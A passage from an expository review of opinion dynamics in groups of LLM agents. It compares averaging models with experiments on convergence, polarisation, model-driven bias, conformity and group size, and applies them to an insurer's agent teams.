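$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\gamma)\, x_i(0)$$

The number γ is the social weight. An agent's final opinion is still a weighted average of everyone's starting opinions, but the averages now differ from agent to agent, so disagreement can last. The numerical agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiment followed a rule of this kind.

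Take two clusters of equal size, one at 30 and one at 70, with a social weight of 0.4. Suppose that agents give 90% of their attention to their own cluster and 10% to the other. In the first round, an agent at 30 hears an average of 34. It moves to 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 30 = 31.6, while agents in the other cluster move to 68.4. The gap has shrunk from 40 to 36.8. It soon stops shrinking, because the starting opinions keep pulling the clusters back. If $a$ is the share of attention that stays within the cluster, the gap settles at

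$$40 \times \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(2a-1)}$$

The gap persists largely because agents keep giving weight to their starting opinions. If they instead give 40% weight to what they hear and 60% to their *current* opinion, the rule becomes a DeGroot model, and the gap keeps shrinking for as long as the clusters have any contact.

| Attention to own cluster | Friedkin-Johnsen: final gap | DeGroot: gap after 10 rounds | DeGroot: gap after 50 rounds |
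|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 35.3 | 17.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Partial separation can permanently preserve most of a difference between clusters if agents hold on to their starting opinions, but otherwise it only delays agreement.

### Why averaging cannot carry anyone past the extremes

In both models, no agent can become more extreme than the group's most extreme starting member. Suppose a cluster's opinions run from 60 to 80. Any weighted average of those opinions also lies between 60 and 80, so everyone is still in that range after one round and, by the same reasoning, after every later round. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) gives this proof for the DeGroot model. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) states the same property for the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which differs only in including agents' starting opinions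 in each average, and those were already in the range. Agents who all start with the same opinion therefore never change it.

The group's average can still shift. If members at 60, 70 and 80 have equal influence, they meet at 70. If everyone gives half their attention to the member at 80 and a quarter to each of the others, they meet at 72.5. Averaging can therefore produce a mild form of group polarisation when the most extreme members carry the most weight. Ohagi's partner rule, which makes agents hear more from committed agents, works in a similar way, but neither mechanism can move anyone past 80.

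Agents can't go past 80 by averaging alone. They could shift their views away from those of agents they disagree with. They could treat a peer's agreement as fresh evidence, as the advisers of Stoner's engineer did when each had a reason the others lacked. Something outside the conversation could also influence them.

Some groups of agents move outside the range of their starting beliefs. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms and give probabilities for the most likely candidates. In each of five further rounds, every agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then answered again. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the agents started with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability they gave to COVID, the correct answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. In 77% of the runs with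 that model, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value. With Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, this happened in about a quarter of runs.

The COVID run looks just like group polarisation. Pokharel and Dantu explain it by a hidden anchor, a position of its own that each agent is pulled towards in every round, whatever its neighbour writes. Compared with averaging alone, adding such an anchor predicted unseen runs much better for Llama, made little difference for Qwen, and made the predictions far worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchor from the agents' answers and had no agent reconsider its diagnosis alone, so the rise could also have come from reading a neighbour's agreement.

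### How far one agent moves another

The most direct measurements of influence between agents come from *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), which tested five leading models of mid-2026. Yang kept an agent's own opinion fixed, varied a neighbour's opinion, and recorded the agent's next answer. The coupling gain is the slope of that answer against the neighbour's opinion. An agent with a gain of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a gain of 1 adopts its neighbour's opinion. At a gain of 0.4, an agent's answer rises by 4 points when the neighbour's opinion rises by 10.

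The gain ranged from 0.15 for claude-opus-4.8 to 0.43 for deepseek-v4-pro. It varied little across 20 repetitions, and rewording the prompt did not change it. In a separate test, the gain was similar for a neighbour's opinion and an impersonal figure (0.47 and 0.50 for DeepSeek, 0.11 and 0.09 for Claude). These agents seem to treat a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence.

Yang also looked for repulsion between agents. In all five models, an agent with a strong opinion that faced a hostile neighbour either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept its own. On Yang's account, two communities of such agents can converge or stay where they are, but they cannot drive each other further apart.

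To test this, Yang placed agents in two communities, one starting low on the scale and the other high. Among agents without special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size, depending on the model. When a prompt gave agents confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs and discount the rest, the final gap was 102% to 109% of the original.

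Yang describes the result for the biased agents as induced polarisation, but it is closer to preserved difference, since a gap of 40 points would have grown to 44 at most. What preserved the difference was an instruction to discount contrary evidence. The default agents closed about half the gap despite being in separate communities, which counts against the insulation view because community structure alone did not preserve the difference.

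### Averaging, or the model's own answer

An older experiment found a similar effect of confirmation bias. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents personas and spread their opinions evenly from −2 to +2. The agents discussed fifteen topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each topic came in two versions, one making a true claim and the other a false one. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a classifier turned the reaction into a number. The average opinion started at 0 and the dispersion at 1.49.

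| Confirmation bias in the prompt | False claims: average | False claims: dispersion | True claims: average | True claims: dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Among agents that remembered every exchange, those without the bias came to reject false claims and, less firmly, to accept true ones, and they lost more than half of their dispersion. The strong version of the bias, which told these agents to believe only supporting information and dismiss everything else, preserved most or all of the dispersion. Among agents that kept a running summary instead, the strong version raised dispersion on true claims to 1.65, slightly sharpening their differences.

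Groups that started out unanimous changed their opinions, which averaging cannot explain. When all ten agents strongly believed that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3, on the side of rejecting that claim. When all ten strongly denied that global warming was real, they softened from −2 to −1.2. Agents that reported their opinions repeatedly without any contact also tended to drift towards the truth, and Chuang and colleagues attributed the consensus to a bias in the model towards accurate information.

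Yang offers a way to tell such a bias from real averaging. One runs the same society from many different starting averages and compares where it ends. If the agents only average, a society that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher, which gives a slope of 1. If the model supplies the answer, the society ends in the same place wherever it starts, which gives a slope of 0. In general, the final average is

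$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\, m_0 + \kappa\, p$$

where $m_0$ is the starting average, $p$ is the answer the model gives alone, and κ measures how far the model's own answer overrides the group. The slope is 1 − κ. The bias, meaning how far the average shifts, is κ(p − m₀). For Claude agents discussing whether the Earth is flat, the slope was −0.07, so κ was about 1. The model alone answered about 2 out of 100, and the societies started at 48 on average. The formula therefore predicts a shift of −46, and Yang measured −46.2.

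Societies of all four models in this test stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting averages on remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food. On the claims that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, the averages fell by 27 to 46 points in Claude and GPT-5.5 societies, fell by less in DeepSeek societies, and hardly moved in Gemini societies.

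A fall towards 0 might only reflect the end of the scale, so Yang also used factual questions with higher answers, such as what percentage of the Earth's surface water covers (about 71). Qwen societies moved to that value whether they started at 15 or at 90. DeepSeek and Gemini societies stayed near their starting average, even though the question has a known answer.

Yang concludes that Chuang and colleagues' explanation conflates two processes, genuine averaging on debatable claims and the model giving its own answer on settled facts. This narrows the older finding without overturning it. Chuang and colleagues tested only topics with known answers, so they had little chance of seeing the averaging, and Yang's evidence comes from newer models. How suspicious to be of an insurance claim is more debatable than the shape of the Earth, which suggests averaging is the more likely process on the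 insurer's boards.

### One neighbour and a whole group

Yang tried to predict how a society of agents would behave from how one agent responds to a single neighbour, and the result was the opposite of the prediction. Six agents debated in ordinary prose, each hearing all the others. Yang had separately measured the group pull, which is how far an agent moves when a whole group argues in prose for a different position.

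| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Group pull in prose | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
| qwen3.7-max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models that responded least to a single neighbour converged, and the other three stayed far apart. The change from numbers to prose doesn't fully explain this, because DeepSeek's gain from one neighbour arguing in prose was still 0.27. Across sixteen models, those with a stronger group pull tended to have a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70), though one model with a strong pull stayed divided.

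In any model that adds up or averages the influence of neighbours, an agent that responds to one neighbour must also respond to several who agree. Yang's results are a problem for such models. Across fifteen language models, those that responded more to one neighbour tended to respond less to several who agreed, with a rank correlation of −0.48, but there were too few language models to rule out chance.

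Differences also persisted in the debates, which had no clusters. Every agent heard every other agent, yet three of the five societies stayed divided because their members barely responded to the group. An operator who finds two teams still disagreeing after a month therefore can't conclude that separate boards are the reason.

### Five levels of homophily

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied the clustering across five networks of 100 agents, with homophily levels of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At 0, agents link only to the opposing group. At 0.5 they link without regard to group, and at 1 they link only to their own. The agents ran on one of two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B. They debated the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part.

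Opinions ran from 0 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement). Half the agents started at 0 and half at 6. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour and accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the agent one step towards the neighbour, and rejecting moved it one step away. After a rejection, the neighbour could also respond and move.

| Homophily | Llama agents | Gemma agents |
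|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | Quick shift to mild or moderate agreement | Still split about 50–50 between the extremes |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | Slower and more variable shift towards agreement | Still split about 50–50 between the extremes |
| 1 | Slow decline of both extremes, ending in many different opinions | Still split about 50–50 between the extremes |

The Llama results fit the insulation view, since more separation meant slower change. Gemma agents kept their differences even at level 0, where clustering could not have protected them. They began to change their opinions only when Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. With that information, many shifted towards agreement when most of their neighbours held opposing opinions, but at full homophily the even split remained almost intact. Since the model and the information provided were the same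 in both conditions, this is the study's clearest case of a cluster preserving a difference.

Group size also mattered. When ten Llama agents started in agreement and ninety in disagreement, most of the population still ended up agreeing at homophily level 0. This is partly expected, because at that level the ninety hear only from the ten. Between 0.25 and 0.75, opinions stayed mostly on the disagreeing side, and at full homophily strong disagreement remained the most common position. Cau and colleagues used only one network for each level of homophily, so some of the differences between levels may come from the particular networks.

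The design can show clusters preserving their differences but hardly any movement to extremes. The agents start at the ends of the scale, where they have no room to move outwards, and the program never changes the opinions of two agents that agree exactly. A cluster of agents with identical opinions therefore keeps them, whatever its members write to one another. A fair test of the first view would start the clusters at 2 and 4 and allow opinions to change when two agents agree.

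The same rule makes Llama's movement at full homophily puzzling. If agents have links only within their own group, every neighbour starts with the same opinion and nobody should move. A likely explanation is the way Cau and colleagues build their networks. They start from a few connected nodes, and only the nodes that join later choose their links by group. If the first few included agents from both sides, some links connected the two groups, even though the paper describes these agents as interacting only with like-minded ones. At least one such link probably existed, because a group with no outside links could not have produced the first change.

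One such link is enough to start the process. An agent at 6 that accepts an argument from an agent at 0 drops to 5. It now differs from its neighbours, so debates between them can change opinions too. A neighbour at 6 that accepts its argument also drops to 5. If the agent at 5 rejects an argument from a neighbour at 6, it moves away from that neighbour, to 4. No agent can rise above 6, so an agent at 6 can only move down. Agents that answered almost at random would also have drifted away from the extremes under these rules, so the decline is not evidence that like-minded company moderates opinions.

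### How long a difference lasts

Clusters that have some contact can preserve a difference indefinitely only if something keeps holding agents to their starting opinions. Agents show little sign of holding to them on their own. Yang tested how well an agent's starting opinion, its previous opinion and its neighbours' average predicted its next opinion. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models whose agents changed their opinions in the prose debates, the starting opinion had a weight of at most 0.08 and the previous opinion dominated. Agents from the other three models changed their opinions too little for the test to work.

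Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar result with 30 agents debating climate change, vaccines or gun control. Across three families of open models, the weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their starting opinions. The insurer's agents likewise receive their brief at the start of each session. A brief sets out a task and may constrain an agent more than an assigned opinion does, but the result is a reason not to assume that repeating the brief is enough to keep agents to it.

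Without such an attachment, even a little contact between the clusters narrows the gap over time. In the DeGroot version of the two-cluster example, the gap halves in about eight rounds if agents give 10% of their attention to the other cluster, and in about 86 rounds if they give 1%. Agents that read a board before every claim could go through 86 rounds in a few days.

Probine and colleagues also tested whether agents gave more weight to neighbours with similar opinions. Allowing for this barely improved their predictions, so similarity had little effect on how agents in these networks weighed the messages they received. Adding a pull towards a single opinion, the same for every agent in the network regardless of its starting opinion, improved the predictions by far the most.

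## The view that the underlying model sets the direction

The shared pull that Probine and colleagues found is the basis for a rival view, that the underlying model largely determines which opinions agents end up with. The other agents that an agent interacts with affect only how quickly its opinion changes and how widely opinions spread across a population. If so, separate boards at the insurer would only slow the two teams' movement towards the model's own position.

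### A pull that all agents share

Probine and colleagues treat an agent's next opinion, on a scale from −1 to +1, as a weighted average of four opinions:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\, x_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\, \bar{x}_i(t) + \lambda_0\, x_i(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the agent's current opinion, $\bar{x}_i(t)$ is the average opinion of its neighbours, $x_i(0)$ is its starting opinion, and $b$ is the opinion towards which the model pulls every agent. The weights λ add up to 1. Fitting this formula to the gun control debates, with a small adjustment for homophily, gave these values:

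| Model | Current opinion | Neighbours | Starting opinion | Shared pull | Target of the pull ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.669 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | +0.85 |
| Qwen3 | 0.680 | 0.051 | 0.000 | 0.269 | +0.64 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.662 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | +0.40 |

Neighbours had almost no influence on Llama agents and the most influence on Gemma agents, which makes Gemma the hardest case for this view. If two clusters of Gemma agents start far apart and have no contact, the formula without the homophily adjustment multiplies the gap between them by about 0.83 at every step, so the gap halves in just under four steps. If the agents give both clusters equal weight, it halves in under two. In both cases, about 1% of the gap or less remains at the end, and all the agents finish at about +0.40. In the DeGroot model, by contrast, clusters without contact stay apart permanently.

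Adding the pull cut the error in predicting a population's average opinion by up to 88%, but it barely improved predictions of how far opinions varied. That fits the idea that a population's direction and its spread have different causes. The pull may not be an opinion, though, because, as Probine and colleagues point out, the term absorbs anything that moves all agents alike, including the prompt's wording and the way they measured opinions. All nine fitted targets, for three models on three topics, were on the supportive side, which could also result from some models' tendency to agree with whatever statement they receive.

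Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the tendency to agree from real opinions. They had pairs of agents exchange arguments for five rounds on twelve topics, from vaccination to whether pizza is better than sushi. After each round, they asked each agent for its opinion on a statement and its negation. An agent with a view on the shape of the Earth reverses its answer when "flat" becomes "not flat", so agreeing with both statements indicates a tendency to agree.

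In most of the six models, a pull towards a particular opinion on the topic had the largest effect, and that opinion largely matched what the model answered when asked alone. The other agent's influence came next. Agreement for its own sake and the second speaker's tendency to follow the first usually mattered less.

Brockers and colleagues then changed the model. They trained five versions of Mixtral, an open model, on Telegram messages about climate change. Each version's 725 messages expressed roughly one level of agreement, and the point its agents converged towards shifted to match that level. This is the most direct causal evidence for the view, because the model changed while the format of the discussion stayed the same. However, the study covers only one topic and conversations between two agents, which are too few to form clusters.

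### Six models with and without discussion

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues compared six recent models in larger groups. Each group had ten agents, all running on the same model, and each agent had a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical or a technology enthusiast who already owns one. The agents spent 20 rounds discussing government subsidies for electric cars. In each round, every agent wrote a statement in response to the previous round and then rated six survey items from 1 to 7.

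Three of the items favoured subsidies, for example by calling them the fastest realistic way to cut transport emissions. The other three opposed them, for example by saying that the market should set the pace of change. The researchers reversed the ratings on the opposing items and converted the average to a scale from −1 to +1. An agent that agreed with everything therefore scored 0, so a tendency to agree was not counted as support for subsidies.

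In the basic condition, every agent read every other agent's statements. Under selective attention, each agent named the peers it took seriously and read only their statements. In the group-identity condition, the researchers gave agents labels that matched their starting stances, described each group's position, and gave more weight to an agent's own group. In the no-discussion control, agents exchanged no statements and only answered the survey repeatedly, with their own recent answers in view.

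The table below shows the final dispersion in each condition. All populations started from the same mixed panel, with a dispersion of 0.47. The control figures for four of the models come from subtracting the reported effect of discussion.

| Model | Everyone hears everyone | Selective attention | Group identity | No discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
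| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In five of the six models, agents' opinions converged even when the agents did not communicate. Claude-opus-5 agents ended about as close together without discussion as they did after 20 rounds of it. Claude-sonnet-5 agents ended further apart when they talked than when they did not. Only gpt-4.1 agents moved apart without discussion, and discussion reversed this.

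Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe group identity as having the strongest effect in the experiment, because it raised the dispersion of gpt-4.1 agents from 0.47 to 0.58. But the same agents reached 0.60 without hearing anybody. The group labels may therefore only have stopped discussion from bringing the agents together, rather than driven them apart. Selective attention seems to have done the same to a lesser degree. Identity did more with claude-sonnet-5, since it kept dispersion at 0.47 in a population that would have fallen to 0.27 without any discussion.

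The researchers also tested five of the six models with a panel of committed personas, made up of five strong supporters and five strong opponents. One supporter was a climate scientist who saw rapid subsidies as a moral necessity, and one opponent led a taxpayers' union. In the control, every agent on every model stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds.

| Model | Dispersion after discussion | Dispersion without discussion | Agents still on their side after discussion |
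|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

The gpt-4.1 supporters who moved from +0.67 to +0.91 belonged to this panel. Discussion is unlikely to have caused their shift, although it looks like group polarisation, because the population as a whole was more divided without discussion than with it. The shift was also one-sided, whereas debate that made both sides more extreme should have moved the opponents outwards too. All ten agents moved by 0.16 on average and the supporters by at least 0.24, so the opponents moved by no more than about 0.08.

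Discussion had a large effect on claude-opus-5, whose committed agents moved by 0.51 on average with discussion and 0.26 without it. The 60% figure needs care because only 20% of the agents crossed to the other side. The remaining 20% presumably ended exactly on the midpoint, which counts as leaving one's side. These figures don't show whether an operator should mind when an agent gives up a stance that an experimenter assigned to it.

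The models ranked in much the same order when the researchers changed the topic to a four-day working week, and their general behaviour also held with 20 agents over 40 rounds. Still, each result rests on three to five runs, and both topics concern economic policy. The control agents neither hear peers nor write statements, so comparing against them does not separate the influence of peers from the effect of writing, through which an agent may persuade itself.

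No population in the study consisted only of agents from one side, so the study does not test how the insurer's forty agents would behave, though it does show how to test this.

### Why earlier experiments need a second reading

Most studies of agent discussion compare opinions at the end with opinions at the start, which is unreliable when agents' opinions change even without discussion. The effect of discussion is the difference in opinion between a population that talked and an otherwise identical one that did not.

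For gpt-4.1 agents on the mixed panel, dispersion fell by 0.13 between the start and the end of the discussion. Measured against the control, discussion lowered it by 0.26. For claude-opus-5 agents, discussion raised dispersion by 0.02 relative to the control, although dispersion fell by 0.31 from start to end. An unchanged value can also mislead, because it can hide an effect of discussion. Under group identity, the dispersion of claude-sonnet-5 agents was 0.47 at both the start and the end, but without the discussion it would have dropped by 0.20.

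Language model agents change their opinions even without neighbours, which weakens some of the evidence that clusters push agents to extremes. Ohagi had no control condition in which agents did not discuss. The behaviour of gpt-4.1, a later OpenAI model, makes it more plausible that Ohagi's GPT-4 agents would have become extreme without any discussion, but does not establish it. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with mathematical models in which an agent without neighbours never changes its opinion, so the comparison cannot separate the neighbours' influence from changes the agents would have made alone.

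The view that clusters preserve differences has the same problem in reverse. If two teams of agents grow more alike, an observer may credit the messages between them, even though each team might have moved just as far alone. Chuang and colleagues guarded against this mistake by including runs without contact.

### Growing conviction and a drift to the right

The simplest form of this view predicts that a group ends up with the answer the model gives when it is alone. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, provide evidence that this is too simple. They ran about 10,000 communities, mostly of 32 agents, on four small models. The agents either answered competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or said whether they agreed or disagreed with political statements. For mathematics, each agent's expertise was the worked solution to a different problem, and for politics,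 each agent had a persona based on a real survey respondent.

A fixed network linked the agents through friendly and unfriendly ties. Each agent's prompt listed messages from friendly neighbours under sources it tends to agree with, and messages from unfriendly neighbours under sources it tends to disagree with. In each of eight rounds, the agent read both lists and voted five times, and its opinion was the average of those votes. It did not see its earlier votes or older messages. Without messages, its prompt would have been the same in every round, so any steady change must come from the messages.

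El and colleagues measured conviction as the average of the squared opinions, which equals 1 when each agent votes the same way all five times. Conviction rose in all four models and on both kinds of question. Some of this rise was likely from the start, because the researchers kept only the questions on which repeated answers varied most. They dropped questions to which a model always gave the same answer, since these left no variation for discussion to act on. The model's own position is strongest on those questions, so the study leaves out the cases that should best fit the view that the underlying model sets the direction.

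On mathematics, the communities became more accurate. In all four models, more communities switched from the wrong answer to the right one than the other way round. On politics, three of the four models drifted to the right:

| Model | Communities leaning right at the start | After eight rounds | Switched left to right | Switched right to left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
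| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | slightly lower | 13% | 15% |

A habit of agreeing cannot explain the drift, because agreement counted as left-wing on six of the twelve statements and right-wing on the other six. With only twelve statements, however, a strong shift on two or three could account for much of the drift.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit the simple version of this view, in which a model's initial opinions predict the direction of drift. Most of its communities leaned left before any discussion, yet discussion moved them to the right. The model still seems to matter, since the four models behaved differently with the same kinds of personas, statements and networks.

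### Social pressure as a formula

El and colleagues explain these results with a model that physicists first developed for magnets. An agent is under social pressure when it disagrees with friendly neighbours or agrees with unfriendly ones. It is also under pressure when its position goes against its own lean. It usually moves to whichever position puts it under less pressure, though not always, because chance plays a part. The probability that agent $i$ supports a statement is

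$$P(s_i = +1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_i}}, \qquad h_i = \beta \sum_j J_{ij}\, s_j + g_i$$

Here $s_j$ is neighbour $j$'s position, +1 for support and −1 for opposition. $J_{ij}$ is +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly tie and 0 for no tie. The number β sets the strength of social pressure, and $g_i$ is the agent's own lean, which depends on its persona and the question.

Suppose an agent has a lean of −1 and β is 1. With no neighbours, it supports the statement 27% of the time. Two friendly neighbours who support the statement raise this to 73%. If one of the two is unfriendly instead, their effects cancel out and the figure returns to 27%.

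El and colleagues got much better predictions when they let friendly and unfriendly ties differ in strength. The fitted weight of a friendly tie ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. The weight of an unfriendly tie was expected to be negative, meaning that agents move away from that neighbour, but it was usually positive, with a maximum of 0.73. Only GPT-4o-mini agents discussing politics clearly moved away from unfriendly neighbours. In most cases, agents moved towards even the neighbours that the prompt had marked as opponents, though less strongly than towards friendly ones. This agrees with Yang's failure to find repulsion and explains why more communities reached consensus than split into lasting camps.

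On mathematics questions, a friendly neighbour with the correct answer also had more influence than one with a wrong answer. Agents apparently responded to the quality of an argument as well as the number of votes, which is reassuring for operators whose questions have checkable answers.

### How a slight lean becomes near unanimity

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a formula of the same family to explain how a group can turn a weak preference into a strong one. In a large group where everyone hears everyone, the average position $m$, from −1 to +1, changes as follows:

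$$m(t+1) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{c\, m(t) + h}{T}\right)$$

The lean that all agents share is $h$, the strength of conformity is $c$, and $T$ measures randomness. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. Take a lean so slight that an agent alone would choose the favoured option 52.5% of the time ($h$ = 0.05, $T$ = 1). The formula then gives these final shares of agents on the favoured side:

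| Conformity | Group starts evenly split | Group starts 90% against |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ($c$ = 0.5) | 55% | 55% |
| Strong ($c$ = 1.5) | 94% | 8% |

When $c/T$ is below 1, the group ends up close to what its members would choose alone. Above 1, a group that starts evenly split magnifies the lean until nearly everyone shares it. But strong conformity can also preserve a large initial majority against the lean, as in the bottom right cell, so the model's preference determines the outcome only if the group doesn't start with such a majority. Something like this may have happened among Ohagi's GPT-4 agents, which went to one extreme on AI rights when they started out balanced and to the other when most of them began as mild supporters.

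Okawa looked for the same effect in practical tasks. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents put together share portfolios, and groups of six agents judged which of two answers to a question was better. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, served as $T$. At low temperatures, the portfolio agents' initial preference for American shares became a consensus within a round or two. Groups of GPT-3.5 agents likewise came to favour answers that GPT-3.5 had written. At higher temperatures, groups better resisted their initial biases. In groups of this size the change is gradual, without the sharp threshold of an infinitely large group, and Okawa finds that mixing different kinds of agent smooths it further.

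The insurer runs forty copies of one model and probably wants consistent decisions, which is a reason to choose a low temperature. Using a single model and using a low temperature both make it easier for a slight lean to become the usual decision.

### Group size

The number of agents can also affect the direction a group takes. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game. In each round, two agents picked at random each choose one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues until the group settles on a word or time runs out.

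An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate the game in groups of many thousands of agents without calling the model again. They tested eleven pairs of words on four models and compared the group's result with a lone agent's first choice.

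Groups sometimes magnified the model's preference. In other cases they created one. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African", and did so more reliably as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when they chose alone, but groups of six or more reversed this preference and favoured "gay". All four models had nearly the same initial tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his".

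In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large group, chance largely cancels out, and the result depends on how the model responds to a mixed record of successes and failures. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A lone agent's first choice can easily differ from the word large groups settle on, because it reflects the model's response to only one of the 1,365 possible memory states, the empty memory.

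These results support the claim that the model sets the direction, but they also show that testing one agent, the easiest way to find that direction, is not enough. Even a trial with three agents may not show what forty will do. The game also differs greatly from a discussion, because its agents earn points for matching, any agent can meet any other, and neither word is inherently better. Flint and colleagues stress that by "bias" they mean a gap between individual and group choices, not a conflict with human values.

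### What the structure of a group can still change

Critics of this view can point out that the same model behaves differently in differently structured groups, but to refute the view, they would have to show that a change in structure alters where the group as a whole ends up. In the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, the dispersion of gpt-4.1 agents ended at 0.34 when all agents heard each other, at 0.44 under selective attention and at 0.58 with imposed identities. These are differences in spread, which the view already attributes to structure.

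El and colleagues found one such case, a question on which a community stayed on its initial side in all four runs on a random network but crossed to the other side in all four runs on a square grid. They say such reversals are uncommon. The networks differed in their ties as well as their shape, since the grid had only friendly ties and the random network had both kinds.

Structure matters more for predicting what individual agents will do. When El and colleagues' formula used only an agent's persona and the question, it predicted changes of opinion little better than chance for three of the four models. Adding the group's average opinion improved the predictions, and adding the actual network of friendly and unfriendly ties improved them further. Part of the improvement comes from their scoring method, which gives changes of opinion as much weight as the far more common cases of no change.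 A forecast based on fixed traits is the same in every round, so it can hardly do well on this score. Even so, an operator who wants to predict which agents will change their minds needs to know which other agents they hear from.

The starting mix of opinions can matter too. Yang's societies barely moved from their initial averages on debatable questions, so there was little change for a model prior to explain. The view is better supported on questions where a model has a definite answer of its own.

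When agents choose whom to hear, a group's structure depends partly on the model, so the reply is also wrong to treat the two as separate. Under selective attention, gpt-4.1 agents strongly preferred peers with similar opinions, with a homophily index of +0.49, while gpt-5.6-sol agents showed no such preference (−0.04). Claude-sonnet-5 agents also favoured similar peers (+0.33), yet their opinions ended up closer together than when they heard everyone. When all the agents started neutral, no preference for similar peers emerged and the population's opinions stayed close together.

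## Whether the causes of human group polarisation operate in agents

The three views differ on whether discussion would move a group of agents that already leans one way further in that direction, leave it roughly where it was, or pull it towards the model's own position. Psychologists attribute polarisation in human groups to the arguments members share, how they compare themselves with one another, and group identity. Agents may not share any of these causes.

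### The French experiment with agents

The closest test is in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, which put agents through the procedure that Moscovici and Zavalloni used with French students. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group clearly leaned positive. They discussed one question until they agreed, then each gave its own rating again. The researchers ran 24 combinations of model and prompt wording, eight for each of three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B).

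Over 24 runs, the group's average moved by −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between runs, which puts the true average shift between about −0.33 and +0.15. The French students' average rating of de Gaulle had risen by 0.28, so these agents probably do not show even an effect that modest. In 21 of the runs, the final average lay between 1 and 2. The size of the shift is not very stable, since one wording of the agents' profiles gave −0.44, and in twelve trial runs with the same starting ratings the groups moved 0.58 towards the centre. But the groups did not polarise with two narrower sets of starting ratings either.

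They then tried to induce the causes of human group polarisation in the agents. In each version, they added one sentence to every agent's profile and compared the result with a matching run without that sentence.

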